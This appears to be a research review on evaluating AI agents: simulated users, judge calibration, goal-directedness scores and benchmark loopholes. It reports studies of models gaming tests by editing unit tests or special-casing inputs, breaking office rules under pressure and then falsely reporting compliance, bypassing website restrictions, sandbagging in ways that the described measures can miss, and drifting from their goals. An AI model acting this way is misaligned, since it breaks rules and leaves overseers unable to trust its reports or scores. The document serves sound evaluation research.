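The participants' own verdicts barely matched τ-bench's automatic score. Of the episodes that the program failed, they considered 70.6% successes, and of those it passed, they considered 33% failures or only partial successes. Either verdict can be wrong. A customer may believe an agent's false claim or count a correct refusal as a failure, and the program may fail good work because of known faults in the original tasks. GPT-5.1, judging the same conversations, rated the agent as much more human-like than the participants did but scored task completion slightly lower.

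Making simulators more realistic is possible but not easy. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct the differences they had found, some features became more human, but the simulator resembled people less overall. In *SpokenUS*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) had more success by training a voice simulator that interrupts, hesitates and gives details gradually. People rated it as more natural than the alternatives, and voice agents performed worse with it than with other simulators.

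The gains from the tool interface also come only from tests with simulated partners. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna played the Craigslist sellers. If it concedes to low offers more readily than people would, the test overstates the value of opening with a low offer. Tests with human partners could show whether it does.

Repeating every conversation with people would cost most testers too much. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds.

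### Correcting a judge or doing without one

If a judge's errors are known, a tester can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of cases that the judge has also scored. The sample gives two numbers: the share of real successes that the judge passes, $q_1$, and the share of real failures that it fails, $q_0$. If the true success rate is $\theta$, the judge's pass rate $J$ should be

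$$J=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{J+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}$$

The main judge in MM-ToolSandBox passed 32 of 44 real successes and failed 54 of 56 real failures, so $q_1\approx0.73$ and $q_0\approx0.96$. If it passed half the episodes in a new test, the corrected success rate would be about 67%.

The correction can't make up for a poor judge. For the judge of simulated users, $q_1\approx0.81$ and $q_0=0.40$, so the denominator is only 0.21. An error of one point in the pass rate therefore changes the corrected score by almost five points, and $q_0$ was estimated from just ten failures. A confidence interval, which the paper also recommends, would show this uncertainty.

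The human labels also need to be right, because *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that their errors carry over into the estimates of $q_1$ and $q_0$. Calibration also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on new cases. The SOTOPIA-π results show how this assumption can fail, since a tester who had calibrated GPT-4 on its own role-play would still have overrated the trained model. Labelling a sample for each agent avoids this problem but takes more human work.

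Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, measure goal completion without a judge. They take unlabelled conversations and add a marker to the end of each. They assume that most of these conversations reached their goal. They then train a small model to predict the last reply and the marker. Given a new conversation, the model should predict the marker if the conversation is complete and further turns if it is not.

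On online shopping tasks, this 8-billion-parameter model was right 92% of the time, the same as a judge with 70 billion. On a mix of database, terminal and question-answering tasks, it was right 98% of the time, against 97% for the judge. It was right only 47% of the time on conversations about programming, probably because they have no clear end, since a user can always ask another question.

For these datasets, however, Soroka and colleagues made the incomplete examples by cutting off finished conversations at a random turn. The high scores show that the model can tell when a conversation has stopped too early. They are much weaker evidence that it can detect a conversation that reaches its usual end but has a wrong answer.

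## Telling goal-directedness apart from capability

A plant that never reaches the table and a price above the buyer's target both lower a model's score. Neither failure shows whether the model lacked a skill it needed or had the skill and didn't use it. Everitt and colleagues designed a set of block-stacking tests to separate these explanations. The reasoning behind the tests goes as follows:

1. How much of a goal a model achieves depends on what it can do and on how much of that ability it uses for the goal.
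2. A low score can therefore mean that the model couldn't do the task, that it made little effort, or that it did badly on purpose.
3. A high score can come from a strong model that made little effort, if the task was easy for it.
4. So a score measures pursuit only if the tester also knows what the model could have achieved.

Finding out what a model could have achieved is the hard part, because a tester sees only what it did. "Effort" here means actions a tester can count, such as taking another measurement or checking one more option, and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

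### Comparing a model with its own best

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness (GD) as

$$\text{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average result of random choices, and $R_{\text{best}}$ is the best average result that a model with the same capabilities could get.

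In the simplest task, the model has to build the highest tower it can from two blocks. Suppose four blocks are 9.5, 9.0, 8.5 and 5.0 cm tall. Two random blocks make a tower of 16 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 18.5 cm. Model A is good at measuring blocks and could average 18.4 cm, but it actually averages 17.2 cm. Model B is bad at measuring and averages 17.0 cm, which is the most it could average.

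$$\text{GD}_A=\frac{17.2-16}{18.4-16}=0.5\qquad\qquad\text{GD}_B=\frac{17.0-16}{17.0-16}=1$$

Model A builds the higher towers, but only model B does as well as it can. A GD of 0 means a model did only as well as random choices would, and a negative GD means it did worse. A GD above 1 means the tester underestimated what the model could do.

The ratio is less stable for weak models because their best result is close to the random one. Raising the estimate of each model's best tower by 0.1 cm would lower GD by 0.02 for model A and by 0.09 for model B.

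### Estimating the best result

Everitt and colleagues estimate $R_{\text{best}}$ by breaking each task into subtasks and testing the model on each separately. For the two-block tower, the subtask is to find the height of a single block. The model can measure the block as often as it likes before answering. Each measurement is the true height plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of that height. The researchers record how far each final answer is from the true height.

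They then simulate a builder that measures blocks exactly as well as the model did. The simulation takes the blocks from a real run, adds one of the recorded errors to each height, and picks the two blocks that then look tallest. If the errors for the four blocks above are −0.1, −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1 cm, the blocks appear to be 9.4, 8.6, 8.8 and 5.1 cm tall. The simulated builder picks the first and third blocks and gets a tower of 18.0 cm instead of 18.5 cm. They estimate $R_{\text{best}}$ by averaging over 10,000 simulated towers.

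The other three tasks work the same way but have more subtasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the highest two-block tower, using noisy measurements | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
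| Plan and Execute | Do the same, then build the towers | The three above, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, then plan and build the two towers | All five |

In Plan and Execute, each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each reply has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The problems are still small, since five blocks can form two towers in only 15 ways.

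### What eight models did

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough that it could be due to chance.

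All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring height was only one step in building a tower. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it didn't, and it built a poor pair of towers. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, although no block in the test is taller than that.

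More measurements would have helped. With one measurement each of the 9.0 and 8.5 cm blocks from the example, a model would get their order wrong about 34% of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each would reduce that to about 11%.

Fewer measurements don't always mean low effort, because a builder doesn't need a precise height for a block that is clearly too short. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured the two most promising blocks four times each and the other two only once, and built the highest possible tower. The GD ratio allows for this because it compares towers, not measurement counts. Most models, though, measured less and also built worse towers than their measuring ability allowed.

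Goal-directedness also differed from task performance in Plan and Execute. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models when they had to plan the arrangement first. No model did the full task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to the best their abilities allowed.

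The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. They compared this order with two other measures. It matched how persistently the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, except for the Gemini models, and the median number of measurements they took in the height subtask, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The mean number of measurements matched much less well, partly because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command. A stable order among eight models is encouraging, but the tasks share subtasks and all involve blocks, so it is weak evidence of how the same models would behave in, say, customer service.

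Prompts had a moderate effect. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement raised its performance on the two-block tower and discouragement lowered it, most clearly with five blocks. They report that even the encouraged model stayed far below its estimated best. This is hard to reconcile with the main results, where the same model came close to full goal-directedness on the same task.

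In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tried ten such prompts on five models and a wide range of writing, coding and reasoning tasks. Prompts that called the task futile or meaningless consistently lowered effort and performance, as rated by a model judge. Encouragement, including the promise of a $1,000 reward, helped some models and not others. But one of the discouraging prompts says there is no point in trying hard. A model that then does less may be doing what the prompt suggests, so these results don't cleanly separate pursuing a goal weakly from obeying a changed one.

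### Does the ratio measure effort?

The calculation treats performance on a subtask as the limit of the model's ability, which is only right if the model does its best. In one height test, the prompt told Gemini 1.5 Flash that it could take as many measurements as it liked. It took three, averaged them and answered 9.26 cm for a block of 9.46 cm. Thirty measurements would have reduced the typical error from 0.55 cm to about 0.17 cm. The recorded error therefore depends partly on how hard the model tried.

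Everitt and colleagues also use the number of measurements in this same subtask as a second measure of goal-directedness, so the resulting accuracy is hard to treat as a measure of capability alone. They assume that small subtasks demand less goal-directedness than long tasks, but a model that made equally little effort on everything would get a GD of 1. A low GD is therefore more informative than a high one, and they acknowledge that a full score on one set of subtasks doesn't prove full goal-directedness.

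A low GD may also reflect a failure of planning, because the model might be able to do every subtask but not see how they fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found that models nearly always had the right approach, although in three of the four tasks they had to add a hint so that every model would reliably understand that its first arrangement might not be the best. They also led the Gemini models through the subtasks in sequence within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so the length of the conversation doesn't explain most of the shortfall. However, leading a model through the steps also does the planning for it, so the improvement could come from the added structure as well as from greater effort.

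The treatment of unfinished runs also affects the score. Everitt and colleagues left out runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This was rare for the larger models and occasional for the smaller ones. Suppose model B, with its GD of 1, had failed to finish 3 of 30 runs. Counting each as a random tower would lower its GD to 0.9. Counting each as a tower of height zero would lower it to −0.7, because GD is calculated relative to the random tower's height of 16 cm. Neither choice is obviously right, so the number of dropped runs should appear next to the score. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, since these often made up the environment's replies.

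Finally, a model may have learned habits in training that compete with the stated goal. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and taking a tenth measurement conflicts with both. Everitt and colleagues compare this to a person who saves energy while working on a task. They argue that it's still useful to know how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt, whatever else it pursues. That seems right if a user wants to know how much work the model will do. But a low GD doesn't show that a model pursues goals weakly in general, since it may be pursuing brevity very consistently.

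### Newer models

All eight models are now well behind the best available, and nobody seems to have published block tests of current ones. The closest later work is *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether each of 15 models did better or worse on the banking tasks in τ²-Bench than its scores on ordinary benchmarks would predict.

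An automated annotator rated seven aspects of each model's work in the banking transcripts, including planning, choosing actions and recovering from errors. A statistical model, fitted only to models from other developers, then predicted each model's average rating from seven benchmark scores covering skills such as reasoning, knowledge and following format rules. The gap between the actual and predicted ratings is a rough counterpart to the shortfall in the block tests.

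Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest gap between its predicted and actual ratings. Its benchmark scores predicted a rating of 68.5 out of 100, but it got 54.8. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did 8.0 points better than predicted. The ranking of the gaps stayed fairly stable when Guo, Xu and colleagues split the tasks into separate groups. But the average prediction error was 4.5 points, so most of the smaller gaps mean little.

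Even a large, stable gap between predicted and actual scores doesn't show low effort, because the prediction is based on what other models with similar scores tend to do, not on tests of the steps that the banking tasks require. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be bad at something that none of the seven benchmarks measures. When Guo, Xu and colleagues restarted three models from identical points in banking conversations, repeated violations of the bank's rules were more common with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with the other two. A general instruction to check the requirements before acting made little difference. The violations might come from a lack of care or a lack of skill.

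*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) gave models 50 rounds to work out which of two partners was better at a job. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds, and it was often the worse one. This resembles measuring each block only once, but the experiment doesn't test whether the models could have compared the partners properly, so the poor choices could reflect a lack of either capability or goal-directedness.

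Models can also waste effort. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), models searching for information could judge that a source was useless but rarely stopped using it for that reason. When the action limit rose from 8 to 16 and the prompt mentioned the limit, they made about twice as many requests to a failing source but succeeded no more often. A tester who counted actions would have mistaken this for greater persistence.

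### Deliberate underperformance

A model that does badly on purpose is "sandbagging". *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two experiments that produced this behaviour. In one, researchers told a model to answer wrongly if the correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model then missed questions that it answered correctly under other instructions. In the other, the prompt gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and added that the model would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. Its score fell, and it mentioned the need to underperform in its written reasoning.

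These low scores are signs of goal-directedness. In the first experiment, the model was prompted to give wrong answers, and in the second, a low score helped it pursue the goal it had been given. Neither experiment shows how often a model would sandbag if nothing in the prompt gave it a reason to. Arghal and colleagues think the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems is limited, often anecdotal and hard to interpret.

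The GD ratio can miss sandbagging. If model A deliberately built low towers but measured blocks honestly in the subtask, its GD would fall. If it also gave wrong heights in the subtask, the estimate of its best result would fall too, and its GD could stay near 1. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it means performing below one's capability, which the tester may not know.

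One way to tell unwillingness from inability is to compare a model with itself. *Propensities Please* gives models the same kind of data-analysis questions with and without a note saying that a high score will lead to the removal of dangerous abilities. A lower score with the note suggests sandbagging, even if the tester doesn't know the model's true limit. This comparison can't detect a model that holds back in both conditions.

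Another method comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. A person guessing on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right, give or take 4 or 5. A person who gets only 10 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. A clearly negative GD in the block tests would be a similar sign, since a model has to know which blocks are tallest to avoid them.

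*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method on small language models instructed to underperform. The models favoured particular positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks the second option will get about a quarter of the questions right if the correct answers are evenly spread, the same as random guessing. A more capable model could also aim for a score just below its real one, which this method would never flag.

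### Looking at single moves and inside the model

In their grid experiments, Arghal and colleagues used a program to find the shortest routes to the target, then compared each of GPT-OSS-20B's moves with those routes. Per-move accuracy is the share of moves that lie on a shortest route.

In the main experiments, a run counted as a success if the model reached the target within 1.5 times the length of the shortest route. A model could step backwards on one move in six and still succeed every time. Per-move accuracy reflects these wasted moves, including any caused by goal drift. It fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on grids without inner walls to 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the target, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the layout of the problem and not to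 surface features of particular maps.

In another variant, Arghal and colleagues built a grid with two equally short routes and put a useless key on one of them.

| Two-route grid | With key | Without key |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Per-move accuracy | 76.0% | 74.3% |

The key seems to have lowered success and raised accuracy, but with about 100 pairs of runs, both differences could easily be chance. The choice of route is more informative, because the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model with no preference between the routes would have done so in about half. Taking the key carried no penalty here, so neither success nor accuracy could have revealed this preference.

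A wrong move can also be a sensible response to a wrong belief. To look for such beliefs, Arghal and colleagues used a probe, a small separate network trained to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly, though it tended to mark several squares around the true positions of the model and the target. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many apparent errors come from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

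That explanation is plausible, but the figure alone is weak support for it. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the target, so even a randomly distorted map would make some wrong moves look right. Averaged over grid sizes, the real map accounted for 86.9% of the model's moves and the reconstructed map for 82.5%. If the reconstruction accurately captured the model's internal map, it should have accounted for more moves than the real map did. Arghal and colleagues attribute the reconstruction's lower score to forcing the probe to name a single position each for the model and the target. When they allowed several candidate positions, the reconstructed maps accounted for more moves than the real one, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

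A probe shows only that information is present in a model, not that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's moves by replacing parts of its internal activity. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the points where the probe read it, had no effect. They could change the moves only by intervening in all layers at once.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) found a more direct link between internal activity and action. The researchers had Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B write short programs in several steps, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting its items. They identified 122 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier text to the current position) whose output encodes the next step. Three tokens before the code for a step began, this output was enough to produce a correct description of the step about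 90% of the time. When the researchers copied the output into an unfinished program in another language, the model wrote the same operation in that language 96% of the time.

This is good evidence that the model represents what it is about to do in a form that guides its actions. It doesn't show how much effort the model will make. A model could represent "measure the block" well and still measure it only once, and Sen Sharma and colleagues note that models of this size don't reliably keep to a goal when they meet obstacles.

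### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we are justified in saying a system has a goal if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. On his view, we don't need to find the goal inside the system.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start with a possible goal and consider agents that pursue it with every degree of success, from none to perfect. They assume that each agent is otherwise as random as possible. MEG is how much better the best-fitting of these agents predicts behavior than pure chance does.

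Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese with probability $p$, then

$$\text{MEG}=p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)+\ln 2$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

MEG doesn't separate effort from ability the way GD does. Suppose some of the mice can always smell where the cheese is, while another has a poor sense of smell and gets it right only 80% of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, so random moves average 0.

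| Mouse | Goes towards the cheese | GD | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good nose, always follows it | 100% | 1 | 0.69 |
| Good nose, sometimes ignores it | 80% | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Poor nose, always follows it | 80% | 1 | 0.19 |
| Good nose, always goes the other way | 0% | −1 | 0.69 |

The two mice that reach the cheese 80% of the time get the same MEG because an observer who sees only the cheese and the moves can't tell them apart. Knowing what each mouse had smelled would let the observer distinguish them, so this information serves the same purpose as the subtask tests in the block experiments. MEG also gives the maximum score to the mouse that always avoids the cheese, since its behaviour is as predictable from the cheese's location as that of a mouse that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative in such cases.

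An experiment in "Measuring Goal-Directedness" supports the premise that success on an easy task is weak evidence that a player is pursuing the goal. The experiment enlarged the target on a small grid from one square to as many as four. The best possible player's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) fell as the target grew, because more ways of moving would have reached it anyway.

MEG is difficult to apply to language models. The calculation requires running many alternative strategies in the same environment, which may be impractical for large tasks. The result also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. If the outcome is the text, any model that always gives the same output counts as fully directed towards writing that text. GD requires only the model's results and a set of subtasks, so researchers can use it on commercial models, but it only works for tasks that divide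 neatly into parts.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. One of its objections is that behaviour rarely distinguishes a goal, such as winning a tennis match, from a slightly more specific one, such as winning it quickly. The block tests have this problem. "Build a high tower without taking too long" predicts Gemini 1.5 Pro's behaviour better than "build the highest tower", so on Dennett's view it better describes the model's goal.

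Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score only describes how well a formal model fits a system. This is a strong objection to using a score to discover a model's goal. It has less force against GD, because the tester has already chosen the goal and measures only how much of the model's ability went towards it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that taking capability into account could resolve some of their problem cases. One of these replaces the mouse with a stone. A stone's best result is the same as its random result, so its GD is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, and this seems right for something that can't act.

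*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that we can often infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour because we have a good idea of what it wants. With a language model, we are unsure of both, which also makes it harder to tell goal-directedness apart from capability. A model that measures each block once may want the highest tower and believe that one measurement is enough, or it may know that one isn't enough and prefer to finish. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark that it should take more measurements favours the second explanation, provided its written reasoning reflects what led to its choice.

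Even a correct account of a model's past behaviour may not predict what it does elsewhere. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives mathematical limits on how accurately anyone can predict an agent's actions in a new environment from its behaviour alone, even if an internal model of the world guides that behaviour. Everitt and colleagues would like goal-directedness to be measured on hundreds of tasks in tens of domains, to find out whether it has predictive power beyond tasks with blocks on a table.

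## What the final score hides about how a goal was pursued

Everitt and colleagues tested subtasks separately, but few benchmarks do, so most readers see only a final score. Experiments on inaction, rule-breaking, goal drift and changing goals show how much of a model's behavior that score can leave out.

### Success without doing anything

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, measured how often an agent can pass τ-bench by doing nothing, which works when the right response is to refuse. An agent that returned only empty responses succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. The empty-response agent succeeded on only 6% of the retail tasks, presumably because fewer of them call for a refusal.

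The policy forbids some airline requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking and checks it against the rules before declining.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists results for 14 models on the 50 public airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, but GPT-5 scored 30%, o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%, all below the empty agent's 38%. GPT-5 passed 15 tasks and the empty agent passed 19, so GPT-5 failed at least four tasks that the empty agent passed. GPT-5 may have made changes that the policy forbids, although the known faults in these tasks could explain some of the failures.

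A model that reads the rules and then refuses deserves its credit, so subtracting 38 points from every score wouldn't fix this. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 tasks, for a published score of 54%. Depending on how many of those were among the 19 that the empty agent also passed, it completed between 8 and 27 of the other 31, or 26% to 87%. Separate pass rates for the two groups of tasks would show the actual figure.

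Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark builders. It covers whether only an agent with the ability being tested can solve a task, and whether a positive result means that the agent solved it. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws on the first point and seven on the second. On SWE-Lancer, a programming test among the ten, an agent could score 100% without resolving any task. When Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, they reduced the overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points.

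Running an empty agent costs almost nothing, so testers could publish its score next to every model's. When the policy forbids a request, they could also require evidence that the agent looked up the booking before declining.

The simulated user can also produce unearned successes. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found τ-bench conversations in which the user confirmed a change and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent never got a chance to make the change and passed by accident.

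### Breaking the rules on the way

Cao and colleagues mainly looked for what they call corrupt success, in which an agent passes τ-bench's check after breaking the company's policy or misleading the customer. They ran three models four times on each retail and airline task. GPT-5 then judged every conversation on six points: whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every question. A conversation that passed τ-bench's check still counted as a success only if it also passed all six.

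| Model | Retail, original | Retail, with six checks | Airline, original | Airline, with six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, as were more than three quarters of Mistral's. Mistral had beaten Kimi on the original retail score, but the checks reversed that ranking. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the retail tasks, but did so without any violation on only 24%.

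On the airline tasks, actions against the policy made up only 24% to 35% of each model's violations. Wrong statements about the policy or the data were more common for Kimi and Mistral. For example, Mistral invented flight details and miscalculated refunds. Such errors do not change the database, but a customer may act on them.

Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline episodes that the judge had marked as corrupt and confirmed about 94% to 95% of each model's cases. This is good evidence that the judge rarely raised false alarms, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the models being judged. If it missed more violations in its own conversations than in the others, its lead in the table is too large.

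A higher violation rate can also result from counting trivial violations. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) applied an automatic checker to 58 episodes in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on τ²-Bench, and found at least one violation in 48 of them, or 83%. But the checker counted every message in which the agent both wrote to the user and called a tool. The instructions forbid this, but few customers would notice or care, and it happened in 128 of 140 Claude transcripts. The 83% is therefore weak evidence of how often the agent did something harmful.

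#### Tasks that an honest agent can't pass

Counting violations requires a judge that recognises them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this requirement by using programming tasks with no honest solution. It adapts tasks from SWE-bench, which uses bugs from real software projects, and LiveCodeBench, which uses short programming problems. Both score a model's code with unit tests, small programs that check its output. *ImpossibleBench* alters these tests to contradict the written specification. For example, if the specification asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, a test might pass only if the function classifies 7 as not prime.

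The prompt tells the model to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the two conflict, so any pass means the model disobeyed. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong expected result and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%.

Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that gave the wrong answer only for the tested input, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true. An ordinary leaderboard would have counted all of these attempts as successes.

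The rates don't show how often GPT-5 cheats when an honest solution exists. They also count only successful cheating, so a weaker model that tries to cheat and fails will look honest.

Zhong and colleagues tried several ways to reduce cheating. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, stricter wording in the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench, a similar change cut it only from 66% to 54%. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped models from editing the tests, but they could still write code for a specific input.

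Another remedy let models flag a task for a human, which ended the episode. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate slightly, from 33% to 38%. So some of the cheating seems to come from a harness that keeps sending back failed work and offers no other way to finish.

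#### Office work that requires stopping short

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) builds similar dilemmas into office work. Its 97 scenarios are set in seven invented organisations, and an agent can complete each task only by breaking a rule. The best permitted result is to do part of the work, stop and report back. The all-goals rate on these tasks therefore cannot exceed the violation rate, and a perfectly compliant agent would score zero on it.

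In one episode, Google's Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. The model tried to sign in the name of an authorised colleague, and when the tool rejected this, it stopped and reported that a signature was missing. The harness told it to continue. After the second such message, it released the payment through an exception meant only for payments that a bank had returned. It had noted this restriction in its reasoning, but wrote in its final report that it had proceeded "as per the documentation". When the user stated the same rule in the request, the model did not release the payment, even after six reminders.

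Lee and colleagues ran each of 12 open models with and without instructions to persist. In the persistent runs, they told the agent not to stop until the work was fully done, and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

| Where the agent learns of the rule | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| The user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

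The agents had rarely overlooked the rules they broke. With persistence, 98.3% of violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared in a tool's output. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down before acting.

The instructions to persist also raised the median number of tool calls from 22 to 41. In the block tests, extra actions such as repeated measurements would have been a sign of stronger goal-directedness. Here, the same instructions also led to more rule-breaking, which fits the concern that models that pursue a goal strongly are more likely to use unsafe means.

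With persistence, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7% of the document rules, while GLM 5.3 broke 1.0%. A low rate can also come from a lack of skill. For example, gpt-oss-20b often didn't use the work tools. Lee and colleagues therefore included a version of each task without the rule, to show whether a model will do the work when nothing forbids it.

An agent's final report is unreliable evidence of what it did. A model judge examined 178 violations and found that the agent falsely reported compliance in 60 and disclosed the violation in 67. These cases all came from tasks on which the model broke the rule only with persistence, so the proportions may differ on other tasks. The benchmark's score doesn't depend on these reports, because a program checks the tool logs and the final state of the protected item.

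In these scenarios, unlike in most offices, everyone who could approve an exception is away and the agent can't send them a request. Some agents that broke a rule might have asked for permission if they could.

Similar behaviour occurs outside tests designed to provoke it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. These examples don't show how common the behaviour is, but a scorer who saw only the data in Claude's answer could not have known how Claude obtained it.

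### Drifting away from the goal

An agent can also obey every rule yet gradually stop working towards its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this in a stock-trading simulation. The model's goal, set in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the record), is either to maximise the fund's profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it holds. The researchers made the goals incompatible, so money spent on stocks that serve one goal does nothing for the other.

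In one setting, the simulation runs for 30 quarters while news articles and stakeholder emails argue for the competing goal but never directly order the model to change. In a harder setting, the prompt tells the model to pursue the competing goal for a while as a step towards its main goal, then return to the main one. The temporary phase lasts up to 64 quarters, and the full record can exceed 100,000 tokens, the word fragments models process.

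Let $\phi$ be the share of the available money that the model puts into stocks that fit its main goal, added up over all the quarters tested. Drift through actions is the shortfall from a baseline run without pressure or a temporary goal:

$$\text{GD}=\phi_{\text{baseline}}-\phi_{\text{test}}$$

If the model invests 80% correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. A score below zero counts as zero.

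Adding up the quarters catches drift that a final check would miss. Suppose a model that should cut emissions receives $1 million in each of ten quarters. In four of them it buys high-emission stocks, and in the last quarter it sells those and buys clean ones. If prices stay constant, it has had $14 million to invest, including $4 million from the sale, and has put $10 million into clean stocks. Compared with a baseline that bought only clean stocks, its drift is

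$$1-\frac{10}{14}\approx0.29$$

At the end, however, the portfolio contains only clean stocks, so a final check would find no drift at all.

#### Which models drifted

Arike and colleagues tested four models. When the prompt only stated the goal of maximising profits, the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had drift scores above 0.9 under pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Telling the models that maximising profits was their only goal and that they should ignore emissions removed almost all the drift.

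The high scores may not show that a model lost track of its goal. A fund manager whose stakeholders object to pollution has some reason to reconsider, and the shorter prompt contains no instruction to ignore stakeholders. The models may have remembered the goal but been too willing to please the people who wrote to them.

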